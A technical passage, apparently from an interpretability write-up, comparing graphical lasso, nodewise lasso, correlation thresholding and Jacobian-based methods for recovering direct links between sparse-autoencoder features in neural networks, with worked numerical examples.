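Sampling error also makes zero entries of the precision matrix nonzero in the estimate. Fattahi and Sojoudi (2017), in *Graphical Lasso and Thresholding*, note that even if the true precision matrix is sparse, a small random error in the sample covariance matrix makes its inverse dense.

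### The graphical lasso

The graphical lasso estimates the precision matrix by finding the positive definite matrix $\Theta$ that minimizes

$$-\log\det\Theta + \operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma\Theta) + \lambda\sum_{i\ne j}|\Theta_{ij}|.$$

The first two terms measure how badly a Gaussian model with precision matrix $\Theta$ fits the data, and without the third term the minimum is $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$. The third term charges $\lambda$ for each unit of an off-diagonal entry's size. An entry therefore stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero improves the fit by more than $\lambda$ per unit. (Some versions also penalize the diagonal.)

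Mazumder and Hastie (2012), in *The Graphical Lasso*, describe an equivalent problem in terms of covariances. The inverse of the estimate, $W$, has the largest determinant among all matrices whose entries differ from those of $\hat\Sigma$ by at most $\lambda$. Wherever the estimate has a link, $W_{ij}$ differs from the sample covariance by exactly $\lambda$. The usual algorithm updates $W$ one column at a time by solving a penalized regression of one feature on the rest. Mazumder and Hastie found that this algorithm occasionally fails to converge.

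In the scikit-learn example, the graphical lasso recovered part of the true structure. It found too many links, but the strongest ones were real. The penalty also made every estimated link weaker than the true one.

This shrinkage can create false links even with unlimited data. Take a chain from $a$ to $b$ to $c$ with positive correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ between neighbors, so that $a$ and $c$ have a correlation of $r_1r_2$. The penalty lowers the two direct correlations to $r_1-\lambda$ and $r_2-\lambda$. For the link between $a$ and $c$ to vanish, their entry in $W$ must equal the product of these lowered values and also lie within $\lambda$ of $r_1r_2$. Both are possible only if

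$$\lambda \ge r_1 + r_2 - 1.$$

With both correlations at 0.9, the false link remains for every positive penalty below 0.8. At $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, the path through $b$ accounts for a correlation of $0.8\times0.8 = 0.64$, but the estimated correlation between $a$ and $c$ can't go below 0.71. This produces a false partial correlation of 0.19, whereas inverting the exact covariance matrix would give zero. The false link does not appear if $r_1+r_2$ is at most 1.

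### The nodewise lasso

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, estimate the same graph through separate regressions:

1. Scale every feature to the same variance.
2. For a feature $a$, find the coefficients $\theta$ on all the other features that minimize
$$\frac1L\sum_t\Big(x_{a,t}-\sum_{k\ne a}\theta_kx_{k,t}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{k\ne a}|\theta_k|.$$
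3. Record the features with nonzero coefficients as the neighbors of $a$.
4. Repeat for every feature, then merge the lists.

The last step needs a rule because, in a finite sample, the list for $a$ can include $b$ even if the list for $b$ does not include $a$. The "and" rule keeps an edge only if each feature is on the other's list, while the "or" rule keeps it if at least one is. With exact covariances and no penalty, the two rules agree, because the two regression coefficients between $a$ and $b$ are both zero exactly when $\Theta_{ab}$ is zero.

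Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the method on a simulated graph with 1,000 nodes, 1,747 edges and 600 observations. After they adjusted the penalties so that both rules returned the same number of edges, each rule found 1,109 true edges and two false ones. The rules had 907 of the true edges in common.

Cross-validation, the common way to choose a penalty, is unsuitable here because it is designed to find the penalty that gives the best predictions on new data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the best penalty for prediction can let in many irrelevant features. In their example, where only one pair of variables is correlated, the probability that this penalty selects the wrong neighbors approaches 1 as the sample and the number of variables grow. They instead set the penalty to limit the probability of joining two unconnected parts of the graph. For 16,384 features and a million independent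 tokens, a limit of 5% corresponds to ignoring correlations below about 0.006.

The nodewise lasso handles the chain correctly. In the regression of $a$ on $b$ and $c$, the penalty lowers the coefficient of $b$ from 0.9 to $0.9-\lambda/2$, which leaves a covariance of $0.45\lambda$ between $c$ and the residual. This is just below the $0.5\lambda$ threshold for a nonzero coefficient, so the coefficient of $c$ is zero.

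The method also adapts easily to a neural network. Regressing each feature only on features from earlier layers gives a penalized version of regression along the layer order, with no lists to merge.

### When the estimates recover the true graph

Ravikumar, Wainwright and colleagues (2008), in *High-dimensional covariance estimation by minimizing ℓ1-penalized log-determinant divergence*, compare the conditions for the two methods. Let $\Delta$ be the largest number of neighbors of any feature and $\theta_{\min}$ the size of the smallest nonzero off-diagonal entry of $\Theta$. Up to constants that depend on the covariance matrix, the number of tokens that guarantees recovery is

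$$(\Delta^2+\theta_{\min}^{-2})\log n \quad\text{and}\quad (\Delta+\theta_{\min}^{-2})\log n$$

for the graphical lasso and the nodewise lasso respectively. Ravikumar and colleagues suspect that the square on $\Delta$ comes from their proof and not from the method. The number of features matters little: going from 1,024 to 131,072 multiplies $\log n$ by only 1.7.

These guarantees also require incoherence, which limits how well a feature's true neighbors can predict features that are not its neighbors. For the nodewise lasso, suppose we regress a feature $b$ on the neighbors of $a$, where $b$ is not one of them. We then multiply each coefficient by the sign of that neighbor's coefficient in the regression for $a$. The sum of the results must be below 1 in absolute value. If it exceeds 1, the probability of selecting no false neighbors goes to zero as the sample grows. The graphical lasso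 needs a similar condition on products of features. If $\Gamma$ is the covariance matrix of the products $x_ix_j$, and $E$ contains the true edges and the diagonal, then the absolute values in each row of $\Gamma_{E^cE}\,\Gamma_{EE}^{-1}$ must add up to less than 1.

The condition for the graphical lasso is stricter in both of the examples that Ravikumar and colleagues work out:

| Graph, with correlation $\rho$ along its edges | Graphical lasso | Nodewise lasso |
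|---|---|---|
| Star: one feature linked to three others | $\lvert\rho\rvert < 0.41$ | $\lvert\rho\rvert < 1$ |
| Diamond: four features, all pairs linked except one | $\lvert\rho\rvert < 0.20$ | $\lvert\rho\rvert < 0.5$ |

The diamond has the covariances of a small piece of a layered network, in which two independent earlier features each act with strength $\rho$ on the same two later features. The two later features are the only pair with no link in the precision matrix. When $\rho$ is above about 0.23, the graphical lasso either links the two later features or loses a true edge, at any sample size. At $\rho = 0.23$, each earlier feature accounts for only about 5% of the variance of each later one, so the links don't have to be strong for the method to fail.

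The logarithm in these guarantees depends on activations rarely taking extreme values. If only the features' eighth moments are bounded, the guarantee for the graphical lasso requires the number of tokens to grow faster than the number of features. SAE features that are off on most tokens and occasionally large may be closer to this case. In simulations with long-tailed noise, however, Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that the share of false edges rose only slightly, from 0.8% to 1.4% under one merging rule and from 4.8% to 5.2% under the other.

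### Near copies and long chains

The near copy $a'$ causes problems for both methods. The features $a'$, $a$ and $c$ form a chain with correlations of 0.99 and 0.5, so by the formula above the graphical lasso keeps a false link between $a'$ and $c$ at every positive penalty below 0.49. The true link between $a$ and $c$ disappears once the penalty reaches 0.5. Even with unlimited data, a positive penalty gives the right graph only if it is at least 0.49 and less than 0.5.

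The nodewise lasso only just satisfies its condition, since the sum that must be below 1 is 0.99. In a small sample, it can therefore select the wrong features by chance. In about three out of ten samples of 150 tokens, $a'$ has a higher sample correlation with $c$ than $a$ does. The regression then gives $a'$ a nonzero coefficient and may drop $a$.

A feature that nearly copies the sum of two others violates the condition outright. Suppose

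$$c = 0.5b_1 + 0.5b_2 + \text{noise},$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are independent with variance 1, and $d$ is almost equal to $(b_1+b_2)/\sqrt2$ but has no effect on $c$. A coefficient of 0.71 on $d$ predicts $c$ nearly as well as coefficients of 0.5 on both $b_1$ and $b_2$, and its penalty is $0.71\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$. The nodewise lasso therefore includes $d$ however many tokens there are. An SAE dictionary with one broad feature and two narrower ones that together cover the same contexts could produce this pattern.

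Long chains of strong links cause similar failures. In *Learning Some Popular Gaussian Graphical Models without Condition Number Bounds*, Kelner, Koehler and colleagues (2019) found that the graphical lasso and other popular methods can fail on a graph made of a long path and some small, fully connected groups. One of their alternatives adds neighbors one at a time, always choosing the feature that most reduces the unexplained variance, and then removes those that contribute little. They proved that for walk-summable models, the number of samples this method needs grows only with $\log n$, however strong the correlations are. It was still unknown whether any fast method could do the same for all sparse graphs.

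### When thresholding gives the same answer

The graphical lasso adds nothing to a simple cutoff if the goal is only to find the graph's connected components. Mazumder and Hastie (2011), in *Exact Covariance Thresholding into Connected Components for large-scale Graphical Lasso*, proved that thresholding the sample covariances at $\lambda$ gives the same connected components as the graphical lasso with penalty $\lambda$.

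If the estimate has no links between two groups of features, $W$ is zero between them, so every sample covariance between the groups is at most $\lambda$ and a cutoff at $\lambda$ removes it too. If all those covariances are at most $\lambda$, $W$ can be zero between the groups and stay within its allowed range, and solving the two groups separately solves the whole problem. The cutoff therefore gives the same connected components as the graphical lasso at the same $\lambda$, so researchers who only want the components don't need the graphical lasso.

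Within a component, the graphical lasso can give different edges from a cutoff on the correlations. Consider a chain of three features where neighbors have a correlation of 0.5 and the two ends have a correlation of 0.25. A cutoff of 0.1 links all three pairs, while the graphical lasso at $\lambda=0.1$ drops the false link between the ends and keeps the other two.

Fattahi and Sojoudi give three conditions under which the edges also coincide. They first move every correlation whose magnitude exceeds the cutoff $\lambda$ toward zero by $\lambda$ and set the rest to zero. In their example, the result is a path through four features. Its matrix $M$ has ones on the diagonal and $M_{12}=0.3$, $M_{23}=-0.4$ and $M_{34}=0.2$ for neighbors on the path. The entries for the other three pairs are zero.

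The first condition is that some choice of values for the missing pairs turns $M$ into a valid covariance matrix. This holds here because $M$ is already valid. If such a choice exists, exactly one choice gives an inverse with zeros for all the missing pairs. When the graph is a path, this choice gives each missing pair the product of the values along the path between its two features. Here the products are $0.3\times(-0.4)=-0.12$, $-0.4\times0.2=-0.08$, and $-0.024$ for the two ends.

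The second condition is that each remaining pair's entry in this inverse is nonzero and has the opposite sign to its entry in $M$. The pair's partial correlation then has the same sign as its correlation. The condition holds in the example, where the three entries are −0.33, 0.48 and −0.21.

The third condition requires a gap between $\lambda$ and the absolute values of the correlations that the cutoff discards. The gap must be at least as large as any value that could fill a missing pair, given the shape of the graph and the largest entry of $M$. For this path, the gap must be at least $0.4^2=0.16$. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, for example, the original correlations along the path were 0.5, −0.6 and 0.4. Every discarded correlation must then be at most 0.04 in absolute value.

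Data from a true path would not satisfy this condition. If the four features formed a chain with correlations of 0.5, −0.6 and 0.4 between neighbors, the other pairs would have correlations of −0.30, −0.24 and −0.12. A cutoff of 0.2 on the absolute correlation would keep two false edges, while the graphical lasso at $\lambda=0.2$ would return the correct path.

The graphical lasso and correlation thresholding can also agree on the wrong graph. In the earlier cancellation example, the correlations are 0.5, 0.6 and 0, and the pair with no correlation has a partial correlation of −0.43. All three conditions hold at $\lambda=0.2$, so both methods miss the edge between that pair. The graphical lasso finds it once the penalty falls below about 0.15, but thresholding misses it at every cutoff because the pair's correlation is zero.

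Fattahi and Sojoudi expect their conditions to hold when the penalty is heavy and the graph is sparse. Their easiest test applies only to graphs without cycles, which have fewer edges than nodes. *Sparse Inverse Covariance Estimation for Chordal Structures* (Fattahi, Zhang and Sojoudi, 2017) extends the results to graphs in which every cycle of four or more nodes has an edge joining two nodes that are not adjacent in the cycle. The co-activation graph that Horta and colleagues drew for CIFAR-10 has about 46 times as many edges as nodes, so it is far from the sparse case.

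Finding the same edge in two samples is also weak evidence of a direct link. Luo, Song and Witten (2014), in *Sure Screening for Gaussian Graphical Models*, split measurements of gene activity in half and found that edges from thresholding correlations reappeared in the other half more reliably than edges from the graphical lasso. But a correlation that comes from a mediator or a common cause will reappear just as reliably as one that comes from a direct link.

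### The cost for a large dictionary

A dictionary of 131,072 SAE features has about 8.6 billion pairs. Storing one four-byte number for each takes 34 gigabytes. The following table gives rough numbers of operations for a million tokens, ignoring constant factors:

| Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|
| Covariance matrix, using every activation | $1.7\times10^{16}$ |
| Covariance matrix, using only 100 active features per token | $10^{10}$ |
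| One inversion of the covariance matrix | $2.3\times10^{15}$ |
| Graphical lasso, if the cost grows as $n^4$ | $3\times10^{20}$ |
| Separate regressions on 1,000 preselected features each | $1.3\times10^{14}$ |

Covariances take little computation when few features are active, because the product of two activations is zero unless both features are on. Inverting the covariance matrix doesn't benefit in the same way. In 2011, Mazumder and Hastie wrote that the work in most graphical lasso algorithms grows between $n^3$ and $n^4$ for $n$ variables, and they considered these algorithms almost impractical for much more than 2,000 variables. Computers have improved since then, but if the work grows as $n^3$, 131,072 features take about 280,000 times as much work as 2,000.

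The result on connected components can reduce this computation. If a cutoff splits the 131,072 features into groups of at most 2,000, and the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of features, solving each group separately takes over 4,000 times fewer operations. As Atchadé and colleagues note, splitting helps less when the solution is not sparse enough. A lower penalty can leave almost all the features in one group, as a low cutoff did with the driving-model features. Fattahi and Sojoudi use an explicit formula instead of an iterative solver. The formula is exact for graphs without cycles that meet their conditions, and approximate for other sparse graphs. They used it to solve problems with 80,000 variables in under 30 minutes on a laptop.

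### Screening by correlation

Another way to save computation is to preselect features for each regression. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) describes sure independence screening, which ranks predictors by their correlation with the outcome, keeps the top ones, and runs a penalized regression on those. Luo and colleagues apply the same idea to whole graphs by thresholding the correlation matrix. They prove that with enough data, the feature pairs kept include every true edge, provided no true edge has a correlation too close to zero.

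In finite samples, screening can miss many true edges. Luo and colleagues simulated three kinds of graph with 200 variables and set the cutoff so that about 1% of the absent edges passed. The screen missed between 18% and 27% of the true edges with 1,000 samples, and between 54% and 69% with 100 samples.

More data doesn't help when effects cancel, because the true correlation is then zero. In the cancellation example, screening removes $a$ before the regression for $c$. This loses the edge between $a$ and $c$ and also changes the coefficient of $b$ from 0.8 to 0.6, which distorts the edge between $b$ and $c$.

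A second round of screening can recover the lost feature. After the regression on $b$, the residual $c-0.6b$ has a covariance of −0.3 with $a$, so ranking the discarded features by their correlation with the residual would recover $a$. The method of Kelner and colleagues is similar, since it measures each new feature against the variance that the chosen features leave unexplained.

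## What holds near a linear operating point

If a network is linear, regressing each feature on earlier ones gives the exact direct effects. A trained network's response to small enough changes around any one input is usually close to linear, even though the network as a whole is not. The direct effects are then derivatives, which anyone with access to the model can compute and compare with the estimates. Correlation methods still face two obstacles: a network adds no noise as it runs, and activations recorded from a corpus come from many inputs rather than one.

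### One layer near one input

Let $x$ contain the features of one layer and $y$ those of a later layer that depend on them. The activations $x^*$ that the network computes on one particular input are the operating point. If a researcher changes them by a small amount $\delta x$, the later features change by approximately

$$\delta y = J\,\delta x,$$

where the Jacobian entry $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of $y_i$ with respect to $x_j$. For a layer that multiplies by weights $W$ and then applies a nonlinear function, *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) gives $J = DW$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ contains the slopes of that function at the operating point. If the function is a ReLU, $\max(0,\cdot)$, each slope is 1 or 0. The Jacobian is then the weight matrix with the rows of all inactive neurons set to zero.

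Suppose the small changes in $x$ average zero and have covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$. Multiplying by $\delta x$ or $\delta y$ and averaging gives

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}[\delta x\,\delta x^T]\,J^T = \Sigma_x J^T, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(y) = J\,\Sigma_x J^T.$$

If the earlier features are uncorrelated and all have variance $\sigma^2$, the first formula becomes $\sigma^2J^T$, so the covariances between the layers are the Jacobian times a constant. The correlations are not, because each one also involves the variance of the later feature:

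$$r(x_j,y_i) = \frac{J_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_k J_{ik}^2}}.$$

Suppose one later feature receives an effect of 0.1 from a single earlier feature and nothing from the others, while a second later feature receives an effect of 1 from each of 100 earlier features. The correlation is 1 for the weak link and 0.1 for each of the strong ones. A correlation cutoff of 0.3 keeps the weak link and drops all 100 strong ones, even in this ideal case.

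When the earlier features correlate, $\Sigma_x$ mixes their effects. Take two earlier features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and let $y = 0.5x_1$, so that $x_2$ has no effect. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x,y) = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The correlations with $y$ are 1 for $x_1$ and 0.8 for $x_2$. Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma_x$ undoes the mixing:

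$$\Sigma_x^{-1}\operatorname{Cov}(x,y) = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is ordinary regression, and it works for any $\Sigma_x$ that has an inverse.

The formula for $\operatorname{Cov}(y)$ shows how correlations pass from one layer to the next. If another later feature equals $0.5x_2$, the two later features also correlate at 0.8, although they share no inputs. Even if $x_1$ and $x_2$ were uncorrelated, later features would correlate whenever their rows of $J$ overlapped. For example, $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1$ would correlate at 0.71.

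### A network adds no noise

The regression above did not need any noise in $y$. The precision matrix of all the features together does. In the example, the joint covariance matrix of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8&0.5\\0.8&1&0.4\\0.5&0.4&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last row is half the first, so the matrix has no inverse and the precision matrix does not exist. The same thing happens for any number of features, because in the linear model each such later feature $y_i$ minus its linear prediction from $x$ has zero variance. The formula $\Theta = (I-B)^T\Omega^{-1}(I-B)$ fails because it divides by these variances.

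Adding a little noise makes the matrix invertible, but the resulting edges depend on the noise. If the later features have independent noise with variances in the diagonal matrix $\Omega_y$, the part of the precision matrix that belongs to the earlier features is

$$\Theta_{xx} = \Sigma_x^{-1} + J^T\,\Omega_y^{-1}J.$$

The last term comes from shared effects, and it grows without limit as the noise shrinks. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with variance 1, and the later features are $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, each with added noise. If the noise variances are equal, the two shared effects cancel and the partial correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is zero. With noise variances of 0.01 for the sum and 0.1 for the difference, the partial correlation is −0.81. Swapping the two variances makes it +0.81, even though the network's weights are the same in all three cases.

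In real recordings, the covariance matrix is often invertible because a linear function of the recorded features does not predict $y$ perfectly. The residual is either the error of the linear approximation or the effect of an unrecorded input. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore interpret the residuals of their regressions as linearization error in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*.

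The error in a linear approximation can be shared between neurons, unlike independent noise. Suppose $x$ is Gaussian with mean zero, and two later neurons compute $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$. They are never active together, and their marginal correlation is −0.47. Since $\max(0,x) = x/2+|x|/2$ and $\max(0,-x) = -x/2+|x|/2$, regressing each linearly on $x$ leaves the same residual, $|x|/2$ minus its mean. Their partial correlation given $x$ is therefore +1, even though $x$ is the only cause of both neurons and neither acts on the other.

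### When one variable determines another

Statisticians knew about this problem long before anyone applied their methods to neural networks. Most algorithms that infer causal graphs from data assume faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists deterministic relations and cancelling paths among the ways this assumption can fail.

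*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives an example with three variables, where $X$ acts on $Y$, $Y$ acts on $Z$, and $Y$ is a noiseless function of $X$. The PC algorithm, a standard method, starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link if the pair is independent given some set of other variables. Because $X$ determines $Y$, $Y$ adds no information about $Z$ once $X$ is known, so the algorithm deletes the true link between $Y$ and $Z$. It also correctly deletes the link between $X$ and $Z$, because $X$ adds nothing once $Y$ is known, and the resulting graph shows no causes for $Z$.

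Knowing the order of the layers doesn't fully solve this. Suppose "Texas" in the Dallas model has no noise, so it is exactly 0.8 times "Dallas", and "say Austin" still equals 0.3 times "Dallas" plus 0.5 times "Texas". "Dallas" and "Texas" are then exactly collinear, so coefficients of 0.7 and 0 fit as well as the true 0.3 and 0.5. Only the total effect of "Dallas", 0.7, can still be identified, by regressing "say Austin" on "Dallas" alone.

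In a corpus, "Texas" also responds to other words, such as "Houston", so the regression has a unique solution again. Suppose "Texas" equals 0.8 times "Dallas" plus 0.6 times an independent "Houston" feature, also with variance 1. If the regression includes only "Dallas" and "Texas", it gives the correct coefficients of 0.3 for "Dallas" and 0.5 for "Texas". But if "Houston" also directly affects "say Austin" with a strength of 0.3, the coefficients become −0.1 for "Dallas" and 1.0 for "Texas". Adding "Houston" to the regression removes this bias, but the solution is no longer unique because "Dallas" and "Houston" together determine "Texas" exactly. In a noiseless linear network, the regression can therefore separate the two paths only if "Texas" has unrecorded inputs that don't affect the outcome by another route.

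*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews several methods for handling deterministic variables. One from 1996 removes every deterministic variable and studies the rest. In a language model this would leave only the input tokens, since they determine all the activations. Other methods use additional tests to detect deterministic relations, but they can only narrow the answer to a class of graphs that fit the data equally well, and they assume there are no hidden common causes.

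Grouping variables is more promising. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) discusses measurements at neighboring points on a map, which are often so similar that one nearly determines another. Faithfulness can fail among the measurements in a group and still hold between groups. In a network, a researcher could merge near copies of a feature or treat a whole layer as one group. Regressing a later feature on all the features in one earlier layer avoids the collinearity between layers and gives the total effects of that earlier layer's features, without dividing them among the paths through the layers in between.

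### Adding noise on purpose

A researcher could also make the linear model's assumptions true by fixing one prompt, running the network many times, and adding small independent random noise to every feature in each run. To first order, the changes in the features then satisfy $\delta x = B\,\delta x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the added noise. Its covariance matrix $\Omega$ is diagonal because the noise is independent across features. The covariance matrix of $\delta x$ is invertible, and hidden common causes can't bias the result because the prompt never changes. Regressing each feature on those in earlier layers therefore recovers every direct effect.

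Adding noise only at the input would not be enough. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) analyzes a language model with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in its input embedding. To first order, the change in a later hidden state is the Jacobian $J$ times that noise, so the hidden state's covariance is $\sigma^2JJ^T$. This covariance reflects the input's effect on the hidden state, but the input noise determines all the later changes, so this setup has the same problem as the Dallas model.

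Control engineers use a similar method for systems whose equations they don't know. *DATA-DRIVEN PRONTO* (2025) estimates Jacobians from slightly perturbed runs of a system around one trajectory. It proves that the estimation error shrinks at least in proportion to the size of the perturbations.

This method is roundabout for a neural network, because anyone who can add noise to a feature can also change that feature alone and measure the result, or compute the derivatives. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives the derivatives of one later feature with respect to every earlier one. With the noise method, if the features of one earlier layer and one later layer all receive noise of the same variance, each estimated effect has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt S$ after $S$ runs. A standard error of 0.01 therefore takes about 10,000 runs on a single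 prompt. Making the noise smaller doesn't help, because it shrinks the signal equally.

Adding noise measures the average effect over a neighborhood, which a derivative can't do. If a ReLU neuron has an input of −1, its derivative is zero, so the Jacobian shows no effect. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the neuron switches on in 16% of runs and the regression coefficient is 0.16. This average is useful near the cutoff of a TopK SAE, where a small perturbation can change which features are active and the derivative doesn't account for that change.

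### How far a Jacobian reaches

A Jacobian is useful for interventions only if it stays accurate for changes of a realistic size. Zeroing an active feature can be a large change, and its effect may pass through dozens of layers, so linearization errors can build up. Proven bounds on these errors are much larger than estimates from samples. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares a proven bound for a small synthetic transformer with an estimate from sampled perturbations. Even when multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5, the estimate was at most 1.33% of the bound. The neighborhood where the linear map is provably accurate may therefore be far smaller than the one where it usually works.

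*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for a given input, a "detached" Jacobian reproduces the output embedding of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models to about one part in a million. Detaching means treating certain nonlinear parts of the calculation as constants, much as attribution graphs freeze attention patterns. The ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the output in this way.

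Holding a gate constant when differentiating can reconstruct the output exactly, but it doesn't help to predict the effect of an intervention. For example, let $y = g\,x$, where the gate $g$ equals $x$, and take $x = 3$. With the gate held constant, the slope is 3, and $3\times3$ gives the correct output of 9. The ordinary derivative is 6, and $6\times3 = 18$ does not reconstruct the output. But if $x$ rises to 3.1, $y$ rises by 0.61. The ordinary derivative predicts a rise of 0.6, while the constant-gate slope predicts 0.3.

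Jacobians can also reveal effects that cancel. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighboring layers partly cancel each other in five of seven model families. What a layer adds to the residual stream tends to point against what the previous layer added, with an average cosine of about −0.2. They used the layer's Jacobian to find the directions involved, and some are corrected one for one. If a feature adds 1 along such a direction, the next layer subtracts 1, so the feature's direct effect through the residual stream and its effect through the next layer sum to zero. Paths that cancel therefore occur in practice, and a correlation or a simple ablation can miss both paths.

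### How much the Jacobian changes between inputs

A correlation graph uses activations from many operating points, so it also matters whether their Jacobians agree. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, compared 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B, each from a different input. On a similarity score from 0 to 1, pairs reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and scored lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, the middle layers scored around 0.5. This was similar enough for them to steer the model's output with one fixed set of Jacobians.

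The score is too weak a test for drawing a graph of features. It compares only the directions in which each layer responds most strongly, not the inputs that cause those responses. Two Jacobians can therefore score 1 even if different earlier features drive the same outputs. A Jacobian and its negative also score 1, so the score can't show whether a feature that excites another on one prompt inhibits it on the next.

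Averages are misleading when an effect reverses sign between contexts. Suppose a later feature is $y = x$ in ordinary text and $y = -x$ after a sentence like "today is opposite day", and that each kind of context makes up half of the corpus. If $x$ has a mean of zero and the same distribution in both contexts, the correlation between $x$ and $y$, the regression coefficient and the average Jacobian are all zero, even though $x$ determines $y$ completely on every token. If ordinary text makes up 70% of the corpus instead, all three are 0.4, which is not the effect on any token. Separate regressions for the two contexts give the correct effects of 1 and −1, but a researcher has to know which context each token belongs to.

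Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, measure how much a direction's effects cancel when averaged over contexts. They divide the size of the average response by the average size of the response. This "context coherence" is 1 if a change has the same effect in every context and 0 if the effects cancel completely. If the change has one effect in 70% of contexts and an equal and opposite effect in the other 30%, it is 0.4.

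Ostrow and colleagues built a prediction task around the same kind of reversal. The data contained three hidden two-state variables, and a visible key sometimes flipped how a variable appeared in the text. They showed that context coherence for an optimal predictor equals the average value of the key, which they set to 0, 0.75 and 1 for the three variables. A small transformer trained on the task ranked the variables in the predicted order. But its coherence for the variable with an average key of 0 was well above 0, so the cancellation was less complete than the theory predicts. They suggest that transformers may tend to extract information in a form that doesn't depend on context.

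Measurements on four open language models also showed that the singular values of the average Jacobian, which measure how strongly it amplifies different directions, can lie far from those of the individual Jacobians. The directions that the average amplifies most were more coherent than random ones. A strong average effect is therefore some evidence that contexts agree, since large effects with conflicting signs would have cancelled. If the average effect is weak, the effect may be weak everywhere or strong with opposite signs in different contexts.

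Averaging works better when the inputs have something in common. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) studied how GPT-J and Llama-7b represent relations between words. For some relations, including grammatical word forms, multiplying by an average Jacobian worked nearly as well as an approximation that also adds a constant vector. This suggests computing a separate average for each type of input rather than one for the whole corpus.

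### What a regression over many inputs estimates

If the Jacobian varies, a regression over the corpus must return some compromise between its values. For Gaussian inputs, a result that the statistician Charles Stein published in 1981 shows that the compromise is the plain average. Suppose $x$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and density $p$. The slope of this density is $p'(x) = -p(x)(x-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Integrating by parts, for a function $f$ that doesn't grow too fast, gives

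$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x)] = -\int f(x)\,p'(x)\,dx = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int f(x)(x-\mu)\,p(x)\,dx = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f(x),x)}{\sigma^2}.$$

The last expression is the regression coefficient. For several features at once, the same argument gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J] = \operatorname{Cov}(y,x)\,\Sigma_x^{-1}.$$

The earlier coefficient of 0.5 for $\max(0,x)$ extends to neurons with many inputs. If a ReLU neuron computes $\max(0, w^Tx)$ and its inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, the regression coefficients are $w/2$. These coefficients are useful for drawing a graph because they have the right signs and relative sizes, and an input with zero weight gets a coefficient of exactly zero. But the scaling factor depends on how often the neuron fires. If a bias keeps it off on 99% of tokens, the coefficients become $w/100$. Applying a single cutoff to all neurons would then favor those that fire often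 over those with large weights.

The activations in language models are not Gaussian, so the regression slope can differ from the average derivative, and for sparse features the difference can be large. Suppose $x$ is close to 0 on 99% of tokens and close to 10 on the rest, and $y = \max(0,x-5)$. The derivative is 1 on the active tokens and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 0.01. The regression line runs from near $(0,0)$ to near $(10,5)$, with a slope of about 0.5. This slope correctly predicts the effect of switching the feature from 0 to 10, which raises $y$ by 5. The average derivative predicts the average effect of a tiny change in $x$.

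Researchers disagree about how well Stein's result applies to language models. The debate concerns the Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee and colleagues developed at Anthropic and describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They average the Jacobian from an intermediate layer to the final layer over 1,000 prompts, and use the result to find which words an activation makes the model more likely to say. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses Stein's result to justify the lens as an approximation to the best linear prediction of the model's later states.

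Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues account for this with an exact formula for the gap between the regression coefficients and the average Jacobian, which depends on how far the density departs from a Gaussian and how the output varies with that departure. In Qwen3-8B, they found that both this gap and the error from curvature shrink as the earlier layer gets closer to the final one. Their total error is harder to interpret because it adds squared errors in the output and in the slopes, which have different units. The trend supports regressions between nearby layers more than those across the whole network.

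*How to track your tangent space* (2026) also tested the lens with the exact Jacobian for each input in Qwen, OLMo and LLaMA models. These individual Jacobians performed worse. The paper suggests this is likely because they depend on the context as well as the weights, which adds noise when reading off a general concept. However, that dependence on context is part of the correct answer when predicting the effect of an intervention on one prompt.

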